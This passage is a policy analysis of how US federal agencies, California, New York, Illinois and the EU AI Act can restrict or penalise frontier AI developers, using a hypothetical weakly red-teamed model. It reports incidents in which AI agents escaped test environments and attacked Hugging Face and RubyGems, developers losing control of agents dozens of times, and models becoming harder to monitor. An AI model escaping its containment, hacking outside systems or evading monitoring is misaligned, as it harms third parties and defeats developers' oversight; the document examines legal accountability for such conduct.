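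OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch so that the government could test the model's security first. OpenAI initially released the model to about 20 partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

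In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI described this as a request it had chosen to accept, and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". But sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to release the model publicly without approval. After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source described this to Axios as a green light, but a White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

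The same disagreement came up again later in July, over CNBC's report that officials would have to approve the lists of early-access partners. According to The Next Web, CNBC's source expected officials to make these choices through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI. Officials running a clearinghouse have a decent reason to care who gets a powerful hacking model first, because those organisations can patch their systems before attackers catch up, but their choices also give some companies a commercial head start.

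The White House is formally right, since no statute required OpenAI to wait and no official signed an approval. But Kessler told the House committee that his bureau would have "tools at our disposal" to restrict models from developers who skip the voluntary route. A company that has just seen its main competitor lose its best product for more than two weeks can understand that warning without a formal order. Without an order, the company also has nothing to challenge in court, and there is no record of what the reviewers found or what would have satisfied them.

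### Other borrowed powers

The Defense Production Act mostly helps the government obtain things. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts. The Act also lets a president allocate materials and services for national defence. However, he may use this power to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. That condition suits a shortage of materials better than a model with weak safeguards.

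A supply chain designation lets the Pentagon exclude a vendor it considers a security risk. After Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, the Pentagon designated it under two different laws. In August the California court found one designation unlawful, holding that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The court noted that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The trade association CCIA called that decision troubling because it widens what can count as a supply chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

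A designation based on a failed safety test might survive a court challenge more easily, because documented test results are the kind of evidence the California judge found missing. But according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the designation the appeals court upheld covers only the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, so it does not stop Anthropic from selling to anyone else.

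Ordinary purchasing has the same limit. The California judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, but she rejected Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

Emergency sanctions law covers some transactions that export rules do not, and the Treasury has used it to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress barred its use against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. A related order on foreign threats to communications technology covers imports from adversaries, not American exports. The Harvard essay considers both an even weaker basis for the Fable order than export control. Of the powers written for other purposes that the government has used so far, only export control has led to a model's removal from public use, partly because Anthropic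 could not identify its own users.

### Was the order justified?

The strongest criticism is that nobody outside the government knows what standard Anthropic failed. The four members of Congress asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. A developer would need those answers to avoid a similar order. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says it should do so through a process set out in statute.

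The shutdown came at short notice. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had shared only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The shutdown also hurt people trying to prevent attacks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and that some allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Trump refused a British request for an exemption. A week earlier, he had directed US agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their staff depend on.

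Many critics also suspected a political motive. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to using export controls selectively against a "disfavored firm". Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. But the pressure on OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about hacking ability more generally. Officials ordered Anthropic to act but only made a request of OpenAI, which might reflect a grudge. If Sacks's account is right, it might equally reflect Anthropic's earlier refusal of a request. A published standard would let outsiders check whether officials had treated the two companies alike.

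The government's defenders have a reasonable case too. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. The warning came from an investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. If officials believed the warning, they could not wait months for a new rule, and the is-informed letter let them act three days after launch. Commerce also lifted the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

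Officials also had no better tool for stopping a company that had refused a voluntary request. CAISI could test the model but not restrict it, and Congress had passed no law that would let anyone else do so. This is a good argument for having some emergency power, but a much weaker excuse for the missing explanation, since Lutnick could have halted the model on Friday night and given Anthropic his evidence on Monday.

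## What do the state laws in California, New York and Illinois punish?

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, but three states have. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws punish large developers that withhold required documents, mislead the public or break their own safety promises. A developer that tests honestly, gets alarming results and releases the model anyway does not violate any of these laws, unless it had promised not to release a model with such results.

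### California's first attempt

California nearly adopted a stronger law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers of the largest models from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers would also have had to be able to shut their models down. If a company broke these rules, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it before any harm occurred.

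In the invented case, he could have argued that 300 amateur attempts gave the developer no sound basis for calling the risk reasonable, and asked a judge to delay the model's release until skilled red-teamers had tested it. The judge might have disagreed, since the bill did not say how much testing was enough, but someone outside the company would have made the decision.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether people would use the models in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on more evidence about where the technology was going. The veto also blocked the attorney general's proposed power to seek an early court order, though Newsom did not single out that power in his veto message.

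Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a new approach. They favoured transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, based SB 53 on their advice, which probably made it harder for Newsom to veto. SB 53 leaves out the early court order. It also leaves out the shutdown requirement, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's comparison of the two bills. One version of SB 53 included annual outside audits, but the final law does not. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

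### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's reporting order. "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates, have heavier duties. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

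These are the main duties, from the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws:

| Duty | Who has it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments and the results | The public |
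| Summarise the risks of using models inside the company, usually every three months | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | The police or another suitable authority |
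| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Anyone |
| Let staff who handle these risks report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | The attorney general, federal authorities or managers |

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty. It does not apply to smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under this law for ignoring their duties. Staff who suffer retaliation can sue the company themselves.

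Nobody in the state government has the job of judging the test results. The company publishes its framework and model reports on its website, where the attorney general can read them like anyone else. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law doesn't let it order new tests or a safeguard. A company may publish its model report on the day it releases the model. It may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, although it must generally explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

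### The 300 attempts under California law

If the hypothetical developer is large, it must publish a summary of its biology tests and their results. One sentence accurately reporting the 300 failed attempts might be enough. Whether the developer has broken the law depends mostly on its own framework. If the framework promised that trained biologists would attack every new model and try retraining it to remove its refusals, the developer faces a fine, because it did neither. If the framework promised only "testing appropriate to the risk", the attorney general would have to persuade a court that 300 plain requests fell short of that.

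A developer could report that red-teamers got usable help from its model in 60 of 300 attempts and still release the model legally, unless its framework prohibited the release. It would face a much greater risk of penalties if red-teamers succeeded in 40 of 340 attempts and it hid those successes, because its published summary would be misleading.

California's rule on misleading statements is easier to enforce than the federal law against lying to the government, because SB 53 excuses a false statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely wrote that its model "cannot" help with biological weapons might still be liable if 300 attempts by amateurs were an unreasonable basis for the claim. This is the closest SB 53 comes to penalising weak tests, and a developer could avoid it by not making such an absolute claim.

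### Why a vague promise is safer

Under SB 53, each company writes the rules that the state can fine it for breaking, so a precise promise creates much more legal risk than a vague one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) observed that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and only requires them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that expects to miss its own standard can also lower the standard first. It must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

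The first public dispute over the law was about wording of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

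According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It believed this model could not. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

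Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public case over the release appears to have followed.

OpenAI may well have been right about what its framework meant, but the framework's ambiguity favoured OpenAI, which had written it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

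The laws put some limit on how vague a company can be. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses its danger thresholds, applies protections and uses outside testers. If a company published only a page of good intentions, the attorney general could argue that it had not published a compliant framework. That argument would be harder to make against a document that covered every required topic but committed the company to very little. Developers that signed the EU Code have another reason to be specific, because they promised the AI Office a good deal of detail.

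### New York removed its ban on risky releases

The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban never took effect. Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature by the time she signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the Act's main article with one closely resembling SB 53.

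Hochul had a point, because a company cannot easily tell what a court will consider unreasonable. But legislators could have dealt with that by defining the term or letting an agency define it. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not ban deploying a dangerous model.

New York's RAISE Act makes large developers liable for the same failings as California's law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the amounts in the bill the legislature first passed. Private citizens cannot sue. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The final act omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute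 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York also creates an office to run the law, inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying a share of the office's costs. The listed contents of the statement are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after a hearing.

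The office's power to write rules may matter more. It can consider further reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the two states require identical frameworks, but New York's text says that a framework must describe the company's methods "in detail", and California's does not. The office could not order a better test, but it could perhaps build on those words by requiring developers to publish who attacked a model, how often and with what techniques. In the invented case, such a rule would reveal whether 300 untrained people had each typed one question or a few had typed many.

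### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act follows the California and New York template but also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Illinois was the first state to require these audits.

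Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act. The penalties match New York's, and the audits do not begin until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the requirement to have a framework also takes effect in the later of the act's two phases. Developers must file disclosure statements and pay fees to cover the cost of running the scheme, and private citizens cannot sue under the act, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported when the bill passed.

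Illinois has audits, a routine check that California lacks. An independent verifier can ask for the logs of the 300 attempts and compare them with what the developer promised in its framework. But the audit confirms only that companies comply with their own standards, as *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, so a developer that promised little will pass.

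Audits could even give companies more reason to be vague, because each specific promise is another one an auditor can find fault with. Audits might have the opposite effect if auditors openly reported when a promise was too vague to check. The act's value may depend on how willing auditors are to say this about the companies that pay them.

### A hack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

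An official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the law's four categories of critical incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Hundreds of agents broke out to attack another company, which arguably came close enough. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

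In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, state attorneys general told the company that it might have violated older consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

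California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Some of the allegations still resemble SB 53 violations. The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies and of misleading the public about how closely it monitored its tests. Those policies may differ from the company's published framework, which is the only policy SB 53 requires a company to follow.

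The older laws also let the state seek a court order to stop risky conduct, which SB 53's penalty clause does not. Bonta wants such an order against OpenAI, as well as money, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

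The two sides disagree about that cooperation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). But according to the complaint, OpenAI also told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the investigation has already produced an important fact that SB 53's incident reports did not.

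Four days before Bonta sued, a group of advocacy organisations asked the same court for an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same consumer law as Bonta's suit, and the groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That is a very broad request to make under a statute about unfair business practices. Bonta's request is narrower and is based on a documented attack, so a judge could grant it without deciding whether anyone should build more powerful models. Neither suit would do much about the invented developer, because its weak tests have not yet hurt anybody.

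Bonta has also had influence over OpenAI because it began as a charity. When the company restructured in 2025, he obtained concessions that included a commitment to prioritise safety, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). He does not have this influence over developers that began as ordinary businesses.

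### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted that Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The administration needs a court ruling, an act of Congress or a federal agency with authority over the subject to override one.

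The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested that it might try to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general objected in the same month as Trump's order, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

SB 53 says that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could displace it without a dispute over what the state intended. By mid-November 2026 Congress had not done so. A comprehensive AI bill was still pending, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, as Barmann reported. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as "essentially a national framework", since the biggest developers do business in all three states.

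## What can the European Commission order under the AI Act?

The three American state laws punish dishonesty and broken promises, but the EU AI Act also requires developers to test well. Article 55 requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. A company can therefore break the law by testing poorly, even if it reports that testing honestly. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

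The Commission alone enforces these rules, mostly through the AI Office. A developer must tell it when a model reaches the threshold, but needs no approval to release one. EU chemicals law, by contrast, generally keeps a substance off the market until the company has registered data on it. A dissatisfied AI Office has to work through the following powers, usually while people are already using the model:

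| Power | When the Commission may use it | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | It needs information to assess whether the developer complies | Documents, test logs and explanations |
| Article 92 | That information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Access to the model for the government's own tests |
| Article 93 | A measure is "necessary and appropriate"; some measures have a further condition | Compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
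| Article 101 | The developer broke the rules or failed to cooperate, intentionally or negligently | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left the wording of these four articles alone.

### Getting the evidence

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and to use its formal powers only if talking is not enough, according to a Commission question-and-answer page, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In the invented case, officials would ask who made the 300 attempts to get biological help, and the developer might agree to test again.

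Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance, without first suspecting a breach. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers wrote it.

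Hidden results are much easier to punish under the AI Act than under America's voluntary scheme. If the Commission asked for every attempt and the developer left out 40 successful ones, the answer would be incomplete, and officials would only have to show that the developer was negligent.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company doesn't answer a request from the Commission, the Commission can send a second one, after which the company risks a fine for failing to reply.

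### Testing the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so to judge compliance when the answers to its Article 91 requests are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

The hypothetical developer's logs might be enough to show that it tested the model badly, in which case the first reason would no longer apply. But the logs would not show whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, so the AI Office could still evaluate the model for the second reason.

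The Commission set out the practical details in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Officials may ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it, including more access than the developer's own staff have. With the weights, testers could retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which the hypothetical developer never tried. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' work, because the company could otherwise see their prompts and block only those.

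The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It will probably need to do so often, because its own evaluation unit is small. When choosing an expert, it must consider, among other things, whether that person has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

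### Ordering a fix

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one, so they work much like corrective orders.

Oddly, the Act does not plainly give the Commission the power to tell the hypothetical developer to run its biology tests again. The Commission's power to require compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but not Article 55, which contains the duty to test. The Commission can fine the developer for the poor tests, or run better ones itself.

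The Commission could also demand a safeguard, such as a biology filter, but only if an Article 92 evaluation had already raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The drafters may have thought that this power covered everything Article 55 requires. Read literally, though, the condition means the AI Office has to do the testing that the developer skipped before it can insist on the filter. The condition applies even if the developer had openly reported that its own red-teamers obtained usable help in 60 of 300 attempts. The Commission would not then need to prove dishonesty or poor testing, however, because the power to demand mitigation depends on the risk itself.

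Negotiation may fill the gap. Before requesting any measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the company's commitments binding and close the matter. A developer facing a fine might well include hiring skilled red-teamers in those commitments.

The Act sets no separate condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, except that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A company would argue that the Commission must try milder measures first, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission's spokesman seemed to accept this in September when he spoke of recalls in "extreme cases". The Commission also depends on the company to carry out a recall, and the sanction for refusing under Article 101 is a fine.

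### Blocking a release in an emergency

The July regulation lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission may then order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings over a possible fine. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. This is the closest the EU comes to being able to block a frontier model before release.

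The legal basis for interim measures is weaker than for the other powers, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention them. Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine, and a developer could argue that a power to keep its product off the market is neither. The Commission would presumably reply that proceedings are of little use if the damage happens before they end, and a court may eventually have to decide.

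The Commission would find it hard to justify using this power in the invented case. Relying on three hundred amateur attempts looks like a breach of the duty to test, but it is not evidence of urgent danger. Officials would have to argue that not knowing the model's risks is dangerous enough to justify acting. That might persuade a judge if the model were far better at biology than anything already available, but probably not otherwise.

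### Hearings and fines

Article 94 gives model developers the same procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. Before acting, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible. The Commission would therefore have to give the company its reasons even if it acted as abruptly as the US Commerce Department did over Fable 5.

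The procedure for a fine is slower. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the evidence in full. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and each new request for information restarts this period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

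Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. A developer that challenges a finding of weak testing would get a judge's view on the size of the penalty, whereas Anthropic's customers and competitors never got a judge's view on the Fable order.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice gives officials more specific things to check than whether a set of tests reflects "the state of the art", which lawyers could dispute for years. Besides promising to match the skill of likely misusers, a company that signs the Code agrees to use qualified testers and give them enough time and computing power. The testers should have access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

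An official can check most of this from records. In the hypothetical case, unqualified testers tested the model with its safeguards on. If no outside evaluator had tested it either, the AI Office could list several broken promises without first determining how dangerous the model is.

A company that has promised to use outside evaluators can go without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Few people can test for biological weapons risk, so some companies may use the second exception often.

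Article 101 does not list breaking the Code as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would still have to show that the company broke the Act. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take the company's commitments under the Code into account. Article 101 does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine, though a company that kept most of its commitments could reasonably hope to pay less. A signatory that tested as the Code describes can also cite the Code when officials question its methods, while a company that has not signed must show that its own approach is adequate. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission warned companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta refused to sign that month, but the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed.

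The Code is more useful for challenging weak tests than for challenging alarming results. Because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, the Code cannot settle whether 60 successes in 300 attempts are too many. The AI Office also often has to rely on the company's own account of what it did. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training.

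### What the AI Office has done so far

By 6 December 2026, four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had sent requests for information but had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of a model, an Article 93 measure, formal proceedings or a fine.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August under the heading "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, reports that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the safety requests had not gone to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. She said officials wanted to know how the companies protect their models from theft and monitor their use after release. The questions that came closest to the quality of testing were about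 how much access outside evaluators get and what happens to safety recommendations from outside the company. Separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

The later requests concerned accidents during tests, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations. The companies volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission said it had asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their testing and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

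Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal proceedings that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

One apparent breach takes little technical judgement to assess. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to send a report the Act required about an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission has not announced a penalty for this either.

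Four months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court. The AI Office has set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but does not have enough political backing, resources or expertise to use them immediately.

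### Do the powers cover a model still in testing?

The summer's incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that causes harm during testing, which the drafters did not clearly answer. The Commission says the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. But Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions". An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a stranger's computers is acting in the real world, even though its developer did not intend to test it there.

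Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading seems reasonable, since the duty is supposed to begin with training, but it relies heavily on Article 55 and leaves the exclusion with very little effect.

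Even a clear answer might not help much with this kind of accident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has already shut down the model and moved on to another. He would like regulators to specify what they could require instead, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. The uncertainty would end soon for the invented developer, because it is about to release its model and the Act would clearly apply from that day.

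### How TikTok Lite lost its rewards

The Commission has moved much faster under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. That law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of features like rewards programs before launching them. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in France and Spain. It gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for things like shopping vouchers. The Commission worried that the rewards would be addictive, especially for children.

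On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards throughout the EU as an interim measure. It gave TikTok two days to argue against this. TikTok suspended the rewards itself on 24 April. In August the Commission accepted a binding commitment from TikTok to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the commitment. The case took 105 days from the opening of proceedings.

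TikTok had not produced the assessment on time, and the threat of an order was enough to make the company act, so the Commission did not have to prove that the rewards were addictive.

The Commission would find it harder to act against a frontier model. TikTok gave up a promotional feature launched in two countries, while an AI company would be giving up its main product and might prefer to contest the order. The Digital Services Act also explicitly grants the power to order interim measures, so TikTok had less to dispute. The hypothetical developer did send a report, so officials could not just cite a missed deadline and would have to explain why 300 attempts were not enough.

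### High-risk AI systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants or an AI component in a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this assessment itself.

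Some AI systems need a certificate from an independent verifier, which EU law calls a notified body. These include certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check under other laws. The Act's own procedure, which applies to the biometric systems, deals with poor tests more directly than Article 93 does. The notified body can require the provider to run more tests. If the provider's tests still do not satisfy it, the body must run adequate tests itself where appropriate. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. A provider whose training data fell short has to retrain the system before applying again. Under rules like these, the invented developer could not sell its model until someone had tested it properly.

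National authorities take over once a system is on the market. If they find that it breaks the rules and poses a risk, they can order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. If the provider does not, they can ban or restrict the system. Under Article 82, they can also order the provider to act when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must then remove the danger, which may mean taking the system off the market.

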